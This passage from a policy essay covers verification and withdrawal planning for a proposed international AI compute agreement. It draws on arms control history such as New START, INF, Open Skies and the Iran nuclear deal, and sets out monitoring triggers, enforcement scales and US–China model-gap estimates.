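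Such gaps make governments more likely to assume the worst. The January 2023 finding covered only inspections and meetings. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the chair of the House Armed Services Committee said the American military should assume that Russia had exceeded the limits or would do so.

President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump turned the offer down (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

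Evidence of what the two countries have done since is limited and partisan. In *Гатилов* (Мамров, 2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster, Russia's envoy in Geneva said in July that Washington had not announced an increase in warheads, but was ready to return stored ones to service quickly and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. In November the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no negotiations had begun by December.

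### When late reports say little

Parties to the Paris Agreement owed new national climate plans by 10 February 2025, and only about a dozen met the deadline. By the end of September, 64 of the 195 parties had filed, and about 120 had by the end of the annual climate conference in November. Most governments had also been late in the previous round, in 2020. Many seem to treat the conference as the real deadline, since that is when other governments and the press pay attention.

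Late reporting is a poor sign of declining compliance under the Paris Agreement. If most parties are always late, a government that has lost interest looks much like one still consulting its ministries. Counting late reports works only if members normally file on time. An AI agreement could establish that habit by making shared computing time depend on punctual reports, starting in the first quarter.

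The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and governments dropped talks on a verification protocol in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Since 1987 its members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. About 80 of some 180 members submitted reports each year in the late 2010s, and more recently over 100 of nearly 190 have done so.

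Participation in these reports has always been low, though it has been rising, and it is a weak indicator of compliance. The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s while running a vast secret programme to make weapons from diseases including anthrax and smallpox. Nobody had the right to check the reports through on-site inspections.

### How many agreements anyone checks

Many other arms control agreements have even less oversight. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, took 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 from a database at Uppsala University and sorted them into four levels:

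- Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation: parties can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- No oversight.

Nearly 40 percent of the agreements fell into the last group, more than in any other. States concluded 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

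These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and the published summary gives no rules for borderline cases. The counts give a treaty between two states the same weight as one with 190 members. They reflect what each treaty's text provides for rather than what happens in practice, so New START counts as verified even though it had no inspections for almost six of its fifteen years.

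The zero for the 2000s also makes the decade look worse than it was. Inspectors were still visiting chemical plants under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and dozens of states accepted wider nuclear inspections through additions to existing agreements. The count cannot show that agreements fail because they lack oversight. Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice, but some agreements hardly need inspectors. In 1817, Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, where each could easily see what the other was building.

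At the same event, Wan, Miars and colleagues presented a finer measure in *Trust but Quantify*. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, giving the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. New START scored 56.84 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.35, although it lets observers from its leading members inspect any station at any time. That result suggests that the scores depend heavily on the choice of features and weights. Readers can change the weights in the online version and see how the rankings change.

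A high score for an AI agreement's text would be of limited use. Members would also need to know each quarter whether the inspections and reports were happening.

### A monitoring table for an AI agreement

Four measures would cover most of the early signs. The triggers below are starting points that the members would have to adjust with experience.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Trigger | First response |
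|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Chips delivered, minus chips scrapped and chips declared; check against power use | More than 2% of the declared total | Inspectors count chips at sites they choose |
| Time to grant access | Hours from an inspection request to entry | Any wait over 24 hours | Meeting within three days, then a second visit |
| Reports on time | Share of the quarter's reports that meet the deadline | Below 90% | Offer of technical help, then loss of shared computing time |
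| Unresolved queries | Inspectors' questions open for more than 30 days | More than five | Written answers within two weeks, or a site visit |

The first responses should start without a vote. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could otherwise veto them.

Suppose two countries each declare a million H100 chips and owe 20 reports in the same quarter:

| Measure | Trigger | Country A | Country B |
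|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | More than 2% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Longest wait for access | Over 24 hours | 9 hours | 22 hours (8 a year earlier) |
| Reports on time | Below 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Queries open over 30 days | More than five | Two | Five (one a year earlier) |

Suppose Country A sets off two alarms. Inspectors find that a flood has closed its main port, leaving 35,000 new chips in a customs warehouse and four companies unable to file reports. They count the crates, and the gap in the figures disappears. If the technical body had announced a suspected breach before the count, politicians abroad might already have demanded retaliation. The body should treat the figures as unexplained until inspectors have finished.

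Country B triggers no warning, but it has hidden 10,000 chips, which could pass the MIRI draft's limit in just under three days. The chips would be easy to miss in national power data. A million H100s draw about 1,000 megawatts, so the hidden chips would add only about 10 megawatts to the total.

A lower trigger would catch more hidden chips but cause more false alarms. Suppose the estimates of undeclared chips have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and the technical body checks 30 countries four times a year. A 2 percent trigger would cause about three false alarms a year, but would have only a 16 percent chance of catching Country B's hidden chips in any given quarter. A 1 percent trigger would raise that chance to 50 percent but cause about 19 false alarms a year. The technical body might be able to respond to each of these with a chip count, but responding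 with accusations would probably wreck the agreement.

A better solution is to track individual chips. New START gave every missile a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. With a similar register of serial numbers, inspectors could look for particular missing chips instead of arguing about a percentage. This would work best for new chips, since records of those already sold are incomplete.

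The agreement should also provide for tracking changes over time. Country B's longest wait for access almost tripled in a year and its unresolved queries rose from one to five, although both stayed within the limits. A rule that flagged any measure that at least doubled in a year would have caught both. A government that knows the rules can still stay just inside them, so inspectors should visit some sites at random.

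Quarterly checks may be too slow for new construction. At the fastest pace Finke cites, about four months, a country could build a data centre with only one report due during construction. The technical body should therefore check power data and satellite images at least monthly.

### Whether China would sign and cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), a researcher at an American security think tank and a physicist who has founded chip companies, reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China favours it partly because "Beijing intends to cheat". In their view, courts and regulators would make American companies largely obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain by slowing everyone else down because it is behind in AI models and chips.

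Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control. They add that inspectors cannot usefully verify AI limits, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and move as fast as possible themselves.

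The concern about unequal enforcement is reasonable, since American courts and employees have more room than Chinese ones to resist their government. But American law does not make the United States keep all its promises, as Antigua and Brazil found at the World Trade Organization. China's record is mixed too. It ignored the South China Sea award, but it accepted a WTO appeal procedure and then lost a case under it.

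The usual reply is that rivals design verification because they do not trust each other. The three highest-scoring treaties in *Trust but Quantify* are between Washington and Moscow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how an American-Chinese agreement might work. Each side would declare training runs above a set size in advance, and laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run body would compare those records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access when they did not match. Such a system would rely much less on the honesty of Chinese courts.

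Dodge and Hochberg's own plan also depends on tracking hardware, because a government that wants to deny China chips has to know where the chips go. They concede that chips get past current export controls, but they could fairly answer that imperfect controls still do some good, whereas one hidden cluster could make a ban on training fail.

Daley points out that the verification data that would expose a forbidden training run could also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country could expand its computing power. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads opponents of the agreement to demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they agreed on left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Verification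 could also miss a training run that a state split between companies or countries so that no part looked large enough to declare.

How much doubt to accept is a political decision, and Daley assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country did expect that, it would have little reason to accept monitoring. China could also refuse inspections openly, as Russia did, instead of cheating in secret, and the other members would still need a response that mattered to China.

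Cheating might also start below the national government. During China's clean-air campaign of the 2010s, some local officials under-reported pollution to protect their industries until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials could protect a favoured AI company in the same way, and Beijing might welcome outside help in detecting the cheating.

Congress could reduce the legal imbalance by tying American limits to China's conduct. When the Senate approved New START, it required a yearly report on whether Russia was complying. A law on AI training could require a quarterly certificate that China had admitted inspectors and accounted for its chips, and let the president suspend the limits on American companies if China had not. But a false alarm like Country A's could then free an American company to start a forbidden training run, which might pass the limit within hours.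 The president should therefore be able to suspend the limits only after China had refused access or failed a physical count of its chips.

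## Planning for the departure of a major power

Careful terms on withdrawal and breach make the United States and China less likely to leave an AI agreement, but either might still leave. The remaining members would then have to decide quickly whether to keep their own limits. They would decide better if they had already agreed on who meets, who pays, who keeps the monitoring data and how far they may relax those limits.

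### Whether organisations die when members leave

Most international organisations survive when members leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, unless another body took over its work. Of the 532, 136 died, and only 7 percent of those deaths came after a withdrawal.

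Their survival model estimates how an announced withdrawal changes an organisation's risk of dying the following year, allowing for its region, purpose, size and the world wars. The average withdrawal had no clear effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because deaths and withdrawals are both rare and the imprecise estimate is consistent with anything from a 60 percent lower risk to one six times higher. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that the risk rose when a larger share of members left, but the published version did not.

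Which member leaves matters more for an organisation's survival. When a founding member left, the organisation's risk of death rose about fivefold. But of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, only five died. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011. All twelve survived, and it rejoined six. The model's estimate for powerful members implies almost no risk, probably because no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. This does not mean that losing a large member is good for an organisation.

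The United States and China would be both founders and the most powerful members of an AI agreement, so these two results point in opposite directions, and individual cases are more useful. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money, and Britain and Germany decided to stay, though Britain left in 2012. By contrast, the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries producing aluminium ore, collapsed within a few years after Australia announced its exit in 1991. Australia mined about 30 percent of the world's bauxite.

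A compute limit is more like the bauxite association than the UN body. The UN body could keep helping poorer countries build factories without American money, but the remaining producers have little reason to hold back production if the largest one stops doing so.

### Three arms control agreements that lost the United States

The survival data leave out agreements that have no secretariat, including three arms control agreements that the United States left between 2018 and 2020.

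Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and destroyed 2,692 of them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and later gave the range as 480 kilometres, but inspectors had no right to check because the treaty's inspection rights had ended in 2001. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

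Several former Soviet republics had inherited duties under the INF Treaty, but the treaty had no purpose without the United States and Russia. After the American exit, no inspectorate or regular meeting remained. President Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles the treaty had banned unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed them. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its promise.

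The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory and share the photographs. It had 34 parties when the United States gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. The treaty requires the parties to meet 30 to 60 days after any such notice, and they met on day 45. Russia then asked the others to promise not to pass photographs to Washington and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021.

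The other 32 parties kept the Open Skies Treaty in force. They still have their aircraft, procedures and trained crews, but most are allies with little reason to watch each other, so the treaty has lost most of its purpose.

### The Iran deal after the American exit

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other governments limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent in a typical weapon. Most of the work comes early, so uranium enriched to 60 percent is already close to weapons grade.

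President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for another year. European governments tried to preserve trade with Iran by setting up a company to handle payments, but European firms feared American penalties and the company completed only one transaction. From May 2019, Iran reduced its compliance in steps, usually about sixty days apart.

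| Period | Highest enrichment level | American estimates of breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Deal in full operation | 3.67% | About 12 months |
| July 2019 | 4.5% | Less than 12 months |
| Early 2021 | 20% | 3 to 4 months |
| 2023 | 60% (since April 2021) | About 12 days |

These estimates cover only the time needed to produce enough uranium for one weapon. Building the weapon would take additional time. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten weapons after further enrichment.

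The deal also had an unusual enforcement rule called snapback. A participant could report serious non-performance to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because it had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

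After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with nuclear inspectors. The two countries attacked Iran again in 2026, and the American war was still going on in October, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). The fighting has put Iran's membership of the treaty in doubt. Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), and debated leaving in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said parliament would quickly pass a law once the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Iran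 was therefore still a party in late November and would have to give three months' notice to withdraw.

The American exit was only one cause of this. Iran chose to enrich uranium to 60 percent, and Israel had opposed the deal from the start. But the departure removed the main benefit Iran received from the deal, and the remaining members could not replace it.

### What the remaining members need in the text

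A lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so the right to respond to a material breach does not help the members who stay. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, they must keep their limits or leave too. They need a right to suspend some duties in proportion to what the leaver does. The Iran deal shows why the text must define proportion. It let Iran stop performing "in whole or in part" if sanctions returned, and set no ceiling on the response. An AI agreement could use a scale like this one:

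| What the leaver does | What the others may do |
|---|---|
| Gives notice but still admits inspectors | Prepare sites and staff, with all training limits unchanged |
| Keeps inspectors out of large chip sites | Resume restricted research and assemble chips for a large run |
| Trains above the limit | Train up to the same size, under inspection |
| Readmits inspectors and stops | Return to the old limits within 30 days |

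The third step, like any retaliation in kind, adds to the number of dangerous models. But without it, the United States or China would probably abandon the limits if the other raced ahead. Inspectors would seldom know the exact size of a training run in a country that had expelled them, so the technical body would have to estimate it from the chips and power at the site. An underestimate would allow too small a response, while an overestimate could start the race that the scale is meant to slow.

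Members of the Open Skies Treaty held a conference 45 days after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, which would be far too late for an AI agreement. Members of an AI agreement should meet within 72 hours of a withdrawal notice or an expulsion of inspectors. They should also agree in advance what happens if the meeting reaches no decision, and the scale above could serve as that default.

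Monitoring records need protection as well. Iran stopped giving inspectors access to their camera recordings in February 2021 and had cameras removed in June 2022. The inspectors could not later reconstruct how many centrifuges it had built during the gap. An AI agency should copy its records daily to at least two other countries and employ its inspectors on contracts that do not depend on their home country's membership. It should also settle what information a former member may see. Russia and the remaining members of the Open Skies treaty disagreed about this after the United States left. The MIRI draft names the United States and China as recipients of the technical body's information, so either could leave and claim that it was still entitled to the locations of the other's chips. A departing member's access should end when its notice period expires, or immediately if it shuts out inspectors.

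The loss of a major power's funding is simpler to plan for. Suppose two major powers each pay 35 percent of the agency's budget. If one left, the remaining members would have to pay 54 percent more on average. If each power's share were capped at 20 percent, the increase would be 25 percent. A reserve equal to one year of the largest contribution would give members time to arrange the higher payments. Shared computing clusters should also be spread across several countries, so that the other members do not lose them all when one host leaves.

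A state that leaves should be able to return quickly, but only if it meets strict conditions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that organisations tended to survive when a state that had left came back, though this is partly because no state can rejoin an organisation that has dissolved. The United States retired its two Open Skies aircraft within months of leaving the treaty, which made a return harder. Talks on restoring the Iran deal failed in 2022, partly because Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which the Biden administration could not give. Under an AI agreement, a former member could rejoin on thirty days' notice and on the existing terms, once inspectors had counted its chips. It would also have to hand over or delete any model it had trained above the limit. Otherwise a government could leave, train what it wanted and come back. Inspectors could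 not prove that no copy remained, so some temptation to do this would remain even with the condition in place.

### How long the other power could wait

If China or the United States left an agreement, how long the other could keep its limits would depend partly on the gap between their best models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

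In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. A week after Kimi K3's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was far behind in hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The American lead had not disappeared, but it varied by skill.

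The lag between open models and the frontier is also shrinking. The British institute's estimate fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, at four months since January 2026. Sebastian Raschka estimated a lag of about three months for December.

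Suppose an agreement freezes the best models on both sides, and one country then leaves without the required notice and resumes progress at its old pace. The other country needs three months to train and test a new model.

| Gap between the best models | If China leaves, it catches up after | Latest time for the US to restart | If the US leaves, China's gap after waiting six months |
|---|---|---|---|
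| 3 months | 3 months | At once | 9 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 5 months | 14 months |

The United States could wait a few weeks or months after a Chinese exit, long enough for a serious attempt at diplomacy. But China would be behind from the first day of an American exit, and would fall another month behind for each month it held back. If Chinese leaders expected this, they might insist on a right to restart development as soon as the United States kept inspectors out.

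These estimates come from a period of open competition, and a state that leaves the agreement might move faster or slower. It could move faster by training on the outputs of its rival's existing models and using better algorithms discovered while the agreement was in force. China might be slower than before, especially if other countries cut off its chip supply. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

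If inspectors had already disabled the leaver's chips, the other power could wait longer, provided they had disabled nearly all of them. For a country that started with a million H100s, the earlier assumptions give these times:

| Chips still working | Time to reach the MIRI limit (10^24 FLOP) | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
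| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 16 | 5 years | About 500 years |

Disabling 90 percent of the chips would therefore barely protect the limit, although it would slow a much larger training run. A departing state with no working chips could still buy new ones if somebody would sell them. At the fastest pace Finke cites, it would need about four months to build a data centre, so with a four-month gap the United States could wait five months instead of one. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the departing state had also lost its chip factories and nobody would supply it. The remaining power could then keep its limits for years, though a government planning to race would hardly cooperate.

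### A middle power with a link in the chip supply chain

If the Netherlands left, the danger would be that ASML could sell its chipmaking machines to buyers outside the agreement. Those buyers would need months to install each machine and probably years to produce advanced chips in large numbers. The Netherlands has no AI company close to the frontier, so nobody would need to restart training in the week it left.

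Members would have leverage and time to negotiate. ASML's best machines use German optics and American light sources, so Germany and the United States could hold back parts. They would have to be careful, since chipmakers in member states depend on ASML for repairs. A survival clause that kept export limits in force for three years after withdrawal would be a better arrangement. A Dutch government leaving over costs or lost sales might well honour it, particularly if the other members had promised ASML some compensation, but this is untested.

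South Korea, which makes most of the specialised memory in AI chips, would pose a similar problem. Taiwan would be harder to include, because China claims the island and few governments recognise it as a state. It probably could not join in its own name, so members would have to reach its chipmaker TSMC through export licences and contracts. As the bauxite association showed, a supplier's exit may do no harm for a year or two and still end the agreement if the remaining members cannot replace what it controlled.

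### Whether a two-power core makes the agreement stronger

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for building an agreement around the United States and China. The two countries host most frontier development, both could punish smaller states that cheat, and their joint membership would probably persuade most others to join. Adding more indispensable members would make the agreement more likely to fail. If each indispensable member had a 2 percent chance of leaving in any year, an agreement that needed only the United States and China would have a 67 percent chance of keeping both for ten years. One that also needed three chip-producing states would have a 36 percent chance of keeping all five.

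The opposite view is that the power of two states to enforce the agreement against others is little use once one of them leaves. The INF Treaty also relied on two enforcers, and after one withdrew there was no treaty left to rejoin. If the United States left before the MIRI draft's Council had expanded, China alone could approve inspections and change the training limits for every remaining state. Japan and many European countries would probably leave rather than accept that.

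Enforcement against large states needs both powers, and broader membership would not change that. Open Skies kept 32 members and still lost most of its value. But the two powers do not also have to run the inspectorate, store the only copy of its records and provide most of its money. The other members could elect five reserve members of the Council to take their seats the day either power gave notice. The remaining members could not force a superpower that was racing ahead to stay within the limit, but they could keep inspectors working in every other country and keep a place open for the superpower to return.
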